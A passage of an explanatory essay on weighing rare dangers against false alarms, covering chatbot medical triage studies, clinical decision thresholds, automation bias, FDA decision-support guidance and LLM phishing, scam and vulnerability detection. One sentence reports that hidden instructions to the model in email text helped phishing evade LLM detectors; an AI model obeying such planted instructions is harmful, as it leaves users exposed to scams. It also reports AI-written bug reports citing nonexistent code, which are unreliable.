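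NHS 111 and both chatbots each got nine of the ten cases right. NHS 111 recommended a call from a nurse for acute glaucoma, an eye emergency that needed immediate hospital care. Both chatbots sent a patient with a kidney infection to the emergency department when a family doctor could have treated it. Ten cases are too few to rank the three. A chatbot that missed 45% of emergencies would still have a 5% chance of getting all five of Brown's emergency cases right. Gemini also offered a less urgent option for a suspected life-threatening ectopic pregnancy, but Brown scored the reply as correct because only the most urgent action counted.

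A developer can also make a chatbot work through the questions that nurses use. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, had a language model select the right telephone guideline and answer its questions from the notes on a call. The first "yes" determined the level of care, as it does for nurses. This system chose the right level 95% of the time, compared with 47% for a model that made its own recommendation. On 50 of the scenarios, over-triage fell from as much as 50% to at most 2%. If the right answers came from the same guidelines, the comparison favours the system that could read them. Either way, the people who wrote the guidelines had already decided which symptoms justify an ambulance, so the model didn't have to weigh over-triage against under-triage.

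### Triage tools with real patients

All the tests so far used written cases. For *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026) searched for studies of triage tools with real patients up to November 2025 and found only four. The tools in all four studies followed fixed rules, so the review has no evidence about chatbots built on language models.

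Under-triage in these studies ranged from 2% to 17%, and over-triage from 8% to 29%. The studies defined the errors differently, so the ranges are hard to interpret. The study with the 2% rate counted only missed urgent cases that could have led to harm. None of the studies measured harm directly, for example by following patients to see whether a delay had made them worse.

Human triage isn't perfect either. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses chose the same urgency level as doctors for 53% of children in an emergency department, compared with 76% for ChatGPT 4o and 47% for Grok 3. Some of the disagreements may have been the doctors' mistakes.

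### Where good advice gets lost

A chatbot can do well on complete written cases and still fail to help people who have to describe their own symptoms. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, imagined being the patient, and chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They also listed conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a health website.

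When tested on the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. They did no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and worse at naming a relevant condition.

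Bean and colleagues traced the loss through the conversations:

- **From user to model.** The researchers read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message left out information the model needed. Only 7 of those 16 users mentioned further symptoms later.
- **In the model's replies.** The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 91% to 99% when they had the full scenario.
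- **From model to user.** Fewer than 35% of users' final answers included a relevant condition, so roughly half of the good suggestions disappeared at this stage.

The last step shows a weakness of answering with a list of possibilities. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions that users put in their final answers, 39% were correct, so users did barely better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. But a patient can act safely without picking the right condition if they know that one of the possibilities needs an ambulance, and a chatbot can tell them that directly.

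Accuracy seems to have fallen less between the models and their users for the level of care than for the diagnosis, by at least 12 percentage points compared with 60. People without a chatbot chose the level of care about as well, so this doesn't show that users followed the models' advice. Every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was, and using a chatbot didn't significantly change that.

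The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients did much better than real people, choosing the right level of care 57% of the time and naming a relevant condition 61% of the time. Developers who test a chatbot only on simulated patients may therefore expect too much from it.

The participants weren't ill, and the three models date from 2024. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but that won't help a user who leaves out the decisive symptom unless the chatbot also asks about it. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) lists poor information gathering and users' overreliance among the risks that developers of triage tools should measure, along with both kinds of triage error.

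Even users who describe their symptoms well may get inconsistent advice, and those who ask only once have no way of knowing it. Two participants in Bean and colleagues' study sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. When Xiao and colleagues sent each of their questions twice to newer chatbots, the advice differed in a clinically important way for 6% to 15% of questions, depending on the chatbot.

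## How clinicians and their software handle dangerous possibilities

Doctors had to decide what to do about unlikely but dangerous illnesses long before chatbots existed. Several of their methods consider how bad it would be to miss an illness as well as how likely the illness is. Long use of these methods has also shown how much harm caution can do.

### When to test and when to treat

Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds, which the first section mentioned, tell a doctor when a test is worth doing. Consider a patient who is short of breath and may have a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Blood thinners can save the life of someone with a clot, but can cause bleeding in someone without one. Here are some invented numbers:

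- Treating a patient who has a clot gains 9 units.
- Treating a patient who doesn't have one loses 1 unit.
- A scan detects 90% of clots and gives a false alarm for 10% of patients without one.
- The scan itself, with its radiation and delay, loses 0.05 units.

If p is the probability of a clot, the doctor's options have these values:

- Do nothing: 0
- Treat without scanning: 9p − (1 − p) = 10p − 1
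- Scan, and treat if the result is positive: 0.9p × 9 − 0.1(1 − p) − 0.05 = 8.2p − 0.15

Scanning is better than doing nothing when p is above 0.15/8.2, or 1.8%. Treating at once is better than scanning when 10p − 1 > 8.2p − 0.15, which means p is above 0.85/1.8, or 47%.

| Chance of a clot | Do nothing | Scan first | Treat at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | **0** | −0.07 | −0.90 |
| 5% | 0 | **+0.26** | −0.50 |
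| 60% | 0 | +4.77 | **+5.00** |

Treatment is worthwhile when the probability of a clot is above 10%. If the probability before the scan is 5%, the best guess is that the patient has no clot, but the doctor should still order the scan. At 60%, a clot would remain 14% likely even after a negative scan, so the doctor would treat whatever the scan showed. At 1%, a positive scan would raise the probability to only 8%, so the doctor would withhold treatment either way. The scan has no value at 60% or 1% because it can't change the decision.

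The thresholds also depend on the test. If the scan lost 0.3 units instead of 0.05, it would be worth doing only at probabilities between 4.9% and 33%. In 2004, Kline and colleagues applied Pauker and Kassirer's method to real patients with suspected clots and also got a lower threshold of about 1.8%. They designed an eight-item checklist to identify patients below it, who can go without further tests.

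### The most dangerous diagnosis first

Emergency doctors often consider the possible causes of a symptom in order of danger. When a patient has chest pain, they think about a heart attack, a clot in the lung and a torn aorta before a strained muscle, even if the muscle is the most likely cause. They ask questions, examine the patient and run tests until each dangerous cause seems unlikely enough to stop pursuing, and only then look for the best explanation of the pain.

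Suppose a strained muscle is 80% likely and a delay in diagnosing it would cause 0.1 units of harm, while a heart attack is 2% likely and a delay would cause 100. The expected harm from a delay is 0.08 for the muscle and 2 for the heart attack. The heart attack is 40 times less likely, but it should come first because its expected harm is 25 times as large.

"Ruling out" a heart attack in this way means getting its probability below the testing threshold, not to zero. A doctor who insisted on zero would never stop testing, and every extra test can produce a false alarm. If a healthy patient has ten unrelated tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%.

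A chatbot can follow the same order by first asking about the few symptoms that would require an ambulance. The list needs to be short, unlike the one in the reply to the dizzy user in the previous section.

### Telling patients when to come back

Doctors send home many people who have a small chance of serious illness. To make this safer, they use *safety-netting*, which means telling the patient what changes to come back for. The British family doctor Roger Neighbour, who described the practice in 1987, suggested that doctors ask themselves what they expect to happen if they are right, how they will know if they are wrong, and what they would do then. Almond, Mant and Thompson (2009) recommended that doctors tell the patient that the diagnosis is uncertain, exactly what to look out for, how to get help, and how long to expect the illness to last.

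This can make waiting the safe action. Suppose a feverish child has a 0.5% chance of a serious infection. Missing it would be a loss of 100 units, and a hospital visit that would catch it would be a loss of 0.3.

- Sending the child home without advice has an expected loss of 0.005 × 100 = 0.5, so the hospital is better.
- If advice brings 80% of seriously ill children back early enough to cut the loss to 10, the expected loss of going home is 0.005 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100) = 0.14, so home is better.

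With these numbers, the advice has to bring back at least 44% of the seriously ill children in time. "Come back if you're worried" may not achieve that, because it leaves parents to guess which changes matter. Specific advice matters more from a chatbot than from a doctor, because a chatbot usually can't examine the child or call the next day.

Safety-netting works only if warning signs appear while there is still time to treat the illness. It would be bad advice for someone who may have eaten a death cap, because of the false recovery described earlier.

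### Why trauma systems accept over-triage

Ambulance crews have to decide which injured people to take to a trauma centre, a hospital with surgeons and equipment ready for severe injuries. The American College of Surgeons has advised trauma systems to keep under-triage (taking severely injured people elsewhere) to 5% or less, and to accept over-triage (taking people without severe injuries to a trauma centre) of about 25% to 35% to achieve this. Crews can't see internal bleeding at the roadside, so rules that catch nearly everyone with a severe injury also catch many people without one.

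MacKenzie and colleagues (2006) found that 10.4% of seriously injured American patients treated at trauma centres died within a year, compared with 13.8% of those treated at other hospitals, after adjusting for differences between the two groups. At that rate, trauma centres prevent about one death for every 29 seriously injured patients they treat. If looser rules sent them 29 more such patients and 290 people with minor injuries, the change would prevent about one death and cause 290 unnecessary journeys.

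Accepting over-triage looks worse when a hospital is full. Frykberg studied terrorist bombings and found that a larger share of critically injured survivors died in attacks with more over-triage. Surgeons who are examining people with minor wounds can't operate on someone who is bleeding to death, so over-triage can cause deaths of the kind it normally prevents.

### Scoring a prediction by the decisions it supports

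Accuracy is a poor measure of a medical prediction for the same reason that it is a poor measure of a mushroom app. Vickers and Elkin introduced an alternative called *decision curve analysis* in 2006. It gives each prediction method a score called net benefit:

Net benefit = (true positives)/n − (false positives)/n × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients and t is the action threshold. The factor t/(1 − t) is the harm of an unnecessary action divided by the benefit of a necessary one. At a threshold of 10%, it is 1/9, so the harm of nine unnecessary biopsies equals the benefit of finding one cancer.

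Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a cancer, and a program flags 300 patients, including 90 of those with cancer.

| Policy | Correct predictions | Net benefit at a 10% threshold | Net benefit at a 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume nobody has cancer | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Biopsy everybody | 10% | 0 | 0.091 |
| Biopsy those flagged | 78% | 0.067 | 0.088 |

Assuming that nobody has cancer is the most accurate policy and the best guess for a patient picked at random, but it finds no cancers. If patients get a biopsy when their risk of cancer is at least 10%, the program is as useful as finding 67 cancers per 1,000 patients with no unnecessary biopsies. At a 1% threshold, a missed cancer is so much worse than a biopsy that it is better to biopsy everybody.

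A decision curve plots net benefit for a range of thresholds. In this example, the program is the best of the three policies for any threshold between 1.4% and 30%. Doctors and patients who disagree about how bad a biopsy is can each read the curve at their own threshold, so nobody has to choose one penalty for everyone. Testers could publish similar curves for chatbots that give medical advice. But the curve assumes that people act whenever the prediction crosses their threshold, and the road-salting experiments suggest that many wouldn't.

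### What caution costs

Some of the harms of testing fall on the patient who is tested. Hall and colleagues (2009) reviewed 589 chest scans that emergency doctors had ordered to look for a clot in the lung. The scans showed a clot in 9% of patients, but in 24% they showed something else that needed follow-up, such as a small lump. A few of these findings may have saved a life, but many lead to more scans and months of worry about something harmless.

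Unnecessary emergency visits can also harm other patients. Jones and colleagues (2022) studied emergency departments in England and estimated one extra death for every 82 patients whose move to a ward was delayed beyond six to eight hours after arrival. Much of this delay comes from a shortage of ward beds rather than from people with minor complaints, but a chatbot that advises millions of people can still make crowding worse. If it weighs only the user's own losses, it will recommend somewhat too many visits.

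Warnings also lose their effect when there are too many. Hospital software warns doctors about drug allergies and dangerous combinations. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts. Many of these overrides were justified, because the alerts concerned trivial risks or drugs the patient had taken safely for years. Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that outpatient clinicians overrode about 53% of alerts, and that only about 53% of a sample of those overrides were appropriate. Clinicians who get used to dismissing useless alerts apparently dismiss some useful ones too.

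An alert system can raise many false alarms and still miss most of the cases it is meant to catch. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It raised an alert in 18% of 38,455 hospital stays, yet missed 67% of the 2,552 stays in which patients developed sepsis. Only about 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. Lowering the program's threshold would catch more cases, but staff would have to check even more false alarms. More accurate predictions can reduce both missed cases and false alarms, whereas changing the threshold reduces one and increases the other.

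### Clinicians who follow wrong advice

Clinicians who ignore good warnings can also rely too much on suggestions from an automated system, a tendency called *automation bias*. A doctor may follow a wrong suggestion, or fail to act because the software didn't prompt them to.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. One group's advice contained planted errors in three of the six cases.

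Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The flawed advice contained errors in three of the six cases, so if scores in the other three were unaffected, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared. Using the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group used it. In ordinary practice, doctors would encounter errors less often, but they might also be less alert than people in an experiment.

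Wrong answers may be most convincing when they come with evidence. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone, then decide whether to change their answers after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

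In 48 cases the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. When physicians thought none of the sources supported the AI, they kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the sources at random, so part of the difference may come from harder questions, on which physicians are less sure and more willing to see support. A patient who checks a chatbot's sources could also accept a wrong answer because a source seems to support it, and would have less knowledge to catch the error.

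The AI would have made the patients worse off overall if the 23 new errors were, on average, more than 4.8 times as harmful as the 110 corrections were helpful, but nothing in the study suggests this.

Counting every case where experts agree with software's mistake as automation bias can overestimate how often the software misleads them, because they may have been wrong without it. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with the help of AI, which was wrong in 120 of them. Their final diagnosis matched the AI's mistake in 93 of the 120. In 81 of those 93, they had also been wrong without the AI, so the wrong prediction turned a right diagnosis into a wrong one only 12 times. AI assistance changed 477 diagnoses from wrong to right.

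An older experiment found a much larger effect. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and even among very experienced readers it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

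### One diagnosis or a list

Showing clinicians several possibilities should remind them that the first may be wrong. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this on 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 cases, either alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a single diagnosis, a list of the five most likely with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

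| Form of advice | AI's first diagnosis was right | Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Followed the AI's first diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | +2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the AI's explanation was right. Only the reasoning group did significantly better than radiologists without AI. The list group was the most likely to follow a wrong first diagnosis, although the right answer was further down the list in three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong.

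Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so readers stop thinking of other possibilities, while reasoning about one diagnosis gives them something to check. But each form of advice was wrong in only four to seven cases, and these weren't always the same cases, so the list may have been wrong in cases that were also harder for the radiologists. One of the adjusted analyses also found no significant difference between the list and the reasoning.

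The experiment couldn't measure the main safety benefit of a list. Each radiologist had to name one diagnosis, so a radiologist who would have ordered a test for a dangerous diagnosis listed second got no credit for it. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assess the harm from wrong decisions. It would be better to ask clinicians what they would do next and count how often they would miss an illness that needs urgent treatment.

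*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a language model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less-experienced physicians but not specialists, and that biased lists greatly reduced the benefit. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, consider it an open question whether AI should give a long list or only the top possibilities. A short list may leave out the patient's real illness, while a long one can bury important details or lead to needless tests.

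A sensible compromise is to choose which possible diagnoses to list by danger as well as probability. For example, "Probably a strained muscle; check for a heart attack" lists a likely cause and a dangerous one, and includes what to do about the dangerous one.

### The FDA's four criteria

American regulators have had to take a position on lists. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that helps professionals make decisions. The current interpretation is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency issued on January 29 to replace a version from January 6. Software escapes regulation as a device only if it meets four criteria:

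1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the third criterion as favouring software that gives a list of options. Software that gave only one answer failed, because the agency thought people were more likely to accept a single answer without considering other information. Software that gave a patient's risk of a disease also failed.

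The FDA now tolerates some software that gives a single answer. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) explains that such software still fails the third criterion, but the agency doesn't intend to enforce its rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. The agency could therefore start enforcing them later. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), slides from a March webinar, gives pairs of examples.

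| The FDA doesn't plan to enforce its rules | The FDA still regulates the software |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts heart problems in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms, hospital stays and past antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Recommends one course of care for long-term back pain | Recommends care for sudden back pain after an injury |

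Two of the three pairs depend on urgency. A professional who must act at once has no time to check the basis for the software's output, so software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion. Alarms for stroke and sepsis also remain devices.

### For and against single answers

The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the old rule seemed to require developers to list options in every situation, even when only one treatment was appropriate. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2022), from the law firm Sidley, objected to this from the start, arguing that adding unlikely options could do more harm than good when one outcome is by far the most probable.

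There was also little evidence for the old rule. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* points out that the FDA cites only one article, published by an aeronautics institute in 2004, to support its concern about automation bias. The recent experiments are much better evidence that the bias exists. But they don't show that lists correct it, and the radiology experiment suggests that a list can make it worse.

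The strongest objection to the change is about who decides that one option is enough. Covington notes that the FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate". KevinMD's *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026) warns that this leaves the decision to developers, who may interpret the phrase aggressively under commercial pressure. Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the FDA was often too cautious about low-risk software, but worry about risk scores and likely diagnoses from programs that nobody has properly validated. They also find it unusual that the agency made such changes without seeking public comment.

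One of the FDA's examples allows a program to give a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". In the case of the possible clot, a 2% chance was enough to justify a scan, and many people would call 2% highly improbable. A developer could therefore follow the example and still hide the one possibility that should change what the doctor does. It would be safer to allow a single answer only when every alternative is below its testing threshold. The program could then omit an unlikely, harmless rash but would still have to list an equally unlikely clot.

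The doctor's review gives some protection, since the FDA expects a professional to check and revise the output. But a doctor who sees only "strained muscle" has to think of the clot without help, and the experiments with wrong advice suggest that some doctors won't.

### Software for patients

The exclusion covers only software for health professionals. According to the FDA, software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, although under other policies the agency leaves some low-risk products alone. The distinction makes sense because patients usually lack the training to notice that a dangerous possibility is missing. Yet Covington notes that the new guidance sets no policy for health chatbots or symptom checkers, which patients use without a professional reviewing the answer.

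The FDA has since begun to consider such products more directly. On August 18, 2026, it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments (FDA, 2026). It received hundreds, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes a proposal to judge a device by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Under the second criterion, a program that gives a 98% probability that a patient has no clot would face stricter demands than one that gives the same probability that the patient has no cold.

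## Security decisions: rare threats and false alarms

Most links, files and software packages are harmless, so when someone asks a chatbot whether one is safe, the best guess is usually yes. As with chest pain, the right action can still depend on an unlikely danger. But malicious messages can be much rarer than the illnesses doctors test for, and their senders try to make them look ordinary.

### One malicious message in a thousand

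Suppose one message in 1,000 is malicious, and a detector flags 99% of malicious messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Here is how it sorts 100,000 messages.

| | Harmless | Malicious | Chance that a message is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 999 | 99 | 9% |
| Not flagged | 98,901 | 1 | 0.001% |

Even a flagged message is 91% likely to be harmless, so the best guess is "harmless" with or without a flag. By the threshold formula, the user should open a flagged message only if opening a malicious one is less than about ten times as bad as missing a harmless one (999/99). Losing a bank password is far more than ten times as bad as missing a harmless message, so the safe action is not to open it.

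That doesn't mean the user should delete it. Suppose reading a harmless message is worth 1 unit, opening a malicious one loses 200, and phoning the sender to check costs 0.2. For a flagged message, the options have these values:

- Open it: 0.91 − 0.09 × 200 = −17.1
- Delete it: 0
- Phone the sender, and open it if it is genuine: 0.91 − 0.2 = +0.71

The user has to find the phone number somewhere else, because an attacker would put a false one in the message.

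Sometimes the user doesn't need to know whether a message is genuine. If it warns of a problem with a bank account, the user can open the bank's app, which is the right thing to do either way. A chatbot could say, "This is probably genuine, but don't use the link. Open your bank's app and look for the notice there." Someone who has copied a command from a website can try it first on a spare copy of their files. The command is just as likely to be harmful, but it would do much less damage there.

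### Why the base rate matters

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the same calculation to programs that watch a computer network for break-ins. People tend to overlook the *base rate*, which is how common an event is. Axelsson imagined a small network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A program that caught both intrusions and wrongly flagged one harmless event in 1,000 would raise about 102 alarms a day, and only 2% of them would be real. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag only one harmless event in 100,000. Catching more intrusions makes much less difference. At that lower rate of false alarms, 58% of alarms would still be real even if the program caught only 70% of intrusions.

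An email filter examines every message, but people often ask for advice about messages that already worry them. For *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (2026), Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues collected 1,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether something is a scam. They labelled 716 posts scams, 118 clean and 436 uncertain. They used the last label when even an expert would have needed more information, such as the sender's address.

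If half the messages that people show a chatbot are malicious, a flag from the invented detector is 99% likely to be right. But a message that the detector passes is 1% likely to be malicious, about a thousand times the risk in the ordinary inbox. False reassurance becomes a bigger problem than false alarms. "I see no signs of a scam" may be good enough for a routine newsletter, but not for a message that has already made someone suspicious.

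### Tests of language models

Researchers often test models on collections with a far higher share of threats than an ordinary inbox. *JEV vs. LLMs* (2026) tested four systems at detecting phishing emails, which imitate a trusted sender to steal passwords or money. The best system, Jev, caught 98% of them, and 71% of the emails it flagged were phishing. These figures imply that about half the test emails were phishing and that Jev wrongly flagged about 38% of the legitimate ones. At the same rates, if only one email in 1,000 were phishing, about 1 in 400 of the emails Jev flagged would be phishing. The study recommends using such systems to sort emails for checking, not to block them automatically.

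The next table applies the same base rate to results from four more tests. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) covers emails, and Ji and Kim's *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (2025) tests models on websites. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) covers packages of ready-made code that programmers download, and *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), by Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, covers the search for security flaws in code.

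| Task and system | Threats it didn't flag | Harmless items it flagged | Flags that would be right if 1 item in 1,000 were a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails, Jev | 2% | 38% | 0.3% |
| Phishing emails, Claude Sonnet 4 | 11% | 2.4% | 4% |
| Phishing emails, Grok-3 | 0% | 24% | 0.4% |
| Phishing websites, GPT-4.1 | 6% | 2.9% | 3% |
| Malicious packages, IntelGuard | 6% | 1.5% | 6% |
| Flawed code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8% | 43% | 0.2% |

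At this base rate, more than nine in ten of each system's flags would be false, but some systems' flags are much more informative. A flag from IntelGuard, which uses a language model, multiplies the odds of a threat by about 63 (94%/1.5%), while a flag from Sonnet 4.6 only about doubles them.

The rows can't be used to rank the systems, because the test data differed and some of the tests were small. The email percentages for Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 are consistent with a test set of 9 phishing emails and 170 legitimate ones, or a multiple of those numbers. Ji and Kim's false alarm rate for GPT-4.1 is based on 7 false alarms among 243 websites. Dahiya and colleagues work for a company whose model did best, but *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection* (2026) also found many false alarms from two small open models.

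Dahiya and colleagues also complain that models hedge with "potentially vulnerable" instead of choosing between "vulnerable" and "benign". A hedge is inconvenient for a tester, but it may be the most accurate answer. A confident "vulnerable" can reflect general suspicion. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes a test in which models see the same code before and after a repair, and reports that they rarely judge both versions correctly. If a model calls both versions vulnerable, its answers don't help the programmer tell whether the repair worked.

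### When the model isn't sure

Ji and Kim let GPT-4.1 answer "uncertain", which it did for 5% of phishing sites and 22% of legitimate ones. If half the sites users ask about are phishing, a site labeled "uncertain" has a 19% chance of being phishing, and a site labeled benign has a 1.3% chance. Someone could reasonably read a recipe on a site labeled benign, but shouldn't type a bank password into either kind without checking further.

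An accuracy score can hide the benefit of admitting doubt, as Topcuoglu and colleagues' results show. OpenAI's o1 was the most accurate model with their simplest prompt, recognising 92% of scams and 58% of clean messages, but only 23% of the uncertain ones. The older GPT-4 Turbo did worse overall when prompted to write the best argument for each side before deciding, recognising only 64% of scams and 18% of clean messages.

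However, GPT-4 Turbo labeled nearly all the scams it missed "uncertain". The published figures imply that it called at most about 14 of the 1,295 scams clean, while o1 may have called as many as 98 clean. A user who never clicks on an uncertain message would be safer with GPT-4 Turbo, but would have to check most of their genuine messages too. These models date from 2024, but the same comparison would be useful for newer ones.

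Some scams contain nothing dangerous at first. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) found that models often detected scams built around a link, such as fake toll notices, but struggled with those that start a conversation. A text from a supposed wrong number may lead to a fake investment weeks later. A chatbot can tell the user what to watch for, as doctors tell patients which symptoms to come back for: "This may be an honest mistake, but I'd stop replying if they start talking about money."

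Attackers can also change their messages until a model classifies them as safe. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* reports that attacks such as rewriting the email, translating it, and hiding instructions to the model in the text succeeded 10% to 40% of the time. Because scammers adapt in this way, a model's past accuracy is a less reliable guide to its next answer than it is in mushroom identification, where the mushrooms don't change to fool the model.

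### One detector, two settings

The number of items people have to check also affects how many false alarms they can accept. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) tested a detector of malicious Python packages, which wasn't a language model, with two users. The researchers set it to wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless packages for the maintainers of PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 10% for a large software company.

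Over 37 days, the detector examined 91,949 packages for PyPI. It found about 2.5 malicious packages a day, or roughly 1 in 1,000, and raised 2 false alarms a day. At the more sensitive setting used for the company, PyPI's maintainers could have faced about 250 false alarms a day. The company had only 1,596 packages to check, so that setting produced just over one false alarm a day.

Another detector, *MalGuard* (2025), flagged 144 of 64,348 new PyPI packages, and reviewers confirmed that 113 were malicious. The false alarm rate was about 0.05%, so false alarms needn't outnumber correct ones even when threats are rare. The reviewers checked only the flagged packages, so the result doesn't show how many malicious packages the detector missed.

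### When people stop listening

Clinicians override many drug alerts, and security staff have similar reasons to ignore alarms. When Axelsson wrote, nobody had tested this in computer security, but studies of power station and paper mill operators suggested that most would stop trusting a system if half its alarms were false. Axelsson also mentions old advice among burglars to break in during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms.

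A detector that catches fewer threats can therefore protect people better. Suppose users of the invented detector get tired of its warnings and open half of the flagged messages anyway. They will open about 50 of the 100 malicious messages, including the one it missed. If a detector caught 90% of malicious messages and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless ones, 47% of its warnings would be correct. If users heeded all of them, they would open only the 10 malicious messages it missed.

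Someone who asks a chatbot about a message is probably more willing to listen than someone who sees an automatic warning on every tenth email. That is a reason for the chatbot to answer fully and for an automatic system to interrupt less often.

### Reports of flaws in curl

AI also produces false alarms for people who maintain software. Volunteers and a few paid developers maintain curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In 2025 and early 2026, they received many AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, describes one that cited a function that wasn't in curl and a crash that didn't happen.

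Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, tried several remedies, including asking reporters to declare any use of AI, banning them and shaming them publicly, according to the Linux news site LWN. None of them stopped the flood of reports. The project paid rewards for real flaws, so a reporter could gain from a lucky guess and lost little from a wrong one, like a model taking an exam with no penalty for mistakes. The project ended the rewards early in 2026.

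Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* (2026) that the invented reports have since almost disappeared. But the maintainers now have more work. By May 2026, according to Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se, they were receiving more than one report per day, at least four times the 2024 rate. Most of the new reports describe something real, but they often present an ordinary bug as a *vulnerability*, a flaw that an attacker could use.

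In November, Stenberg (2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*) reviewed 45 supposed vulnerabilities reported by an AI scanning service that Anthropic runs. The maintainers confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and one was so wrong that its suggested fix would have created the flaw it described. Stenberg considers the reports high quality but thinks they label bugs as vulnerabilities far too often. The project had recently raised its own standards, which may explain part of the disagreement, and the service had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity.

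Even when reports are good, the best guess about any one of them is that it isn't a vulnerability. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) says that curl's maintainers confirmed about 15% to 16% of the reports. They still have to read each one, because ignoring a real flaw could expose curl's users to attack. Reviewing reports can cost far more than producing them. Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security, a company that sells security tools, in which an AI scan cost $315 and reviewing its 3,560 findings cost $128,000.

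An AI could reduce this burden by estimating separately how likely the code is to contain a bug and how likely an attacker is to be able to use it. If the AI said "This is a bug, but I haven't found a way to exploit it," maintainers would know that the bug can probably wait.

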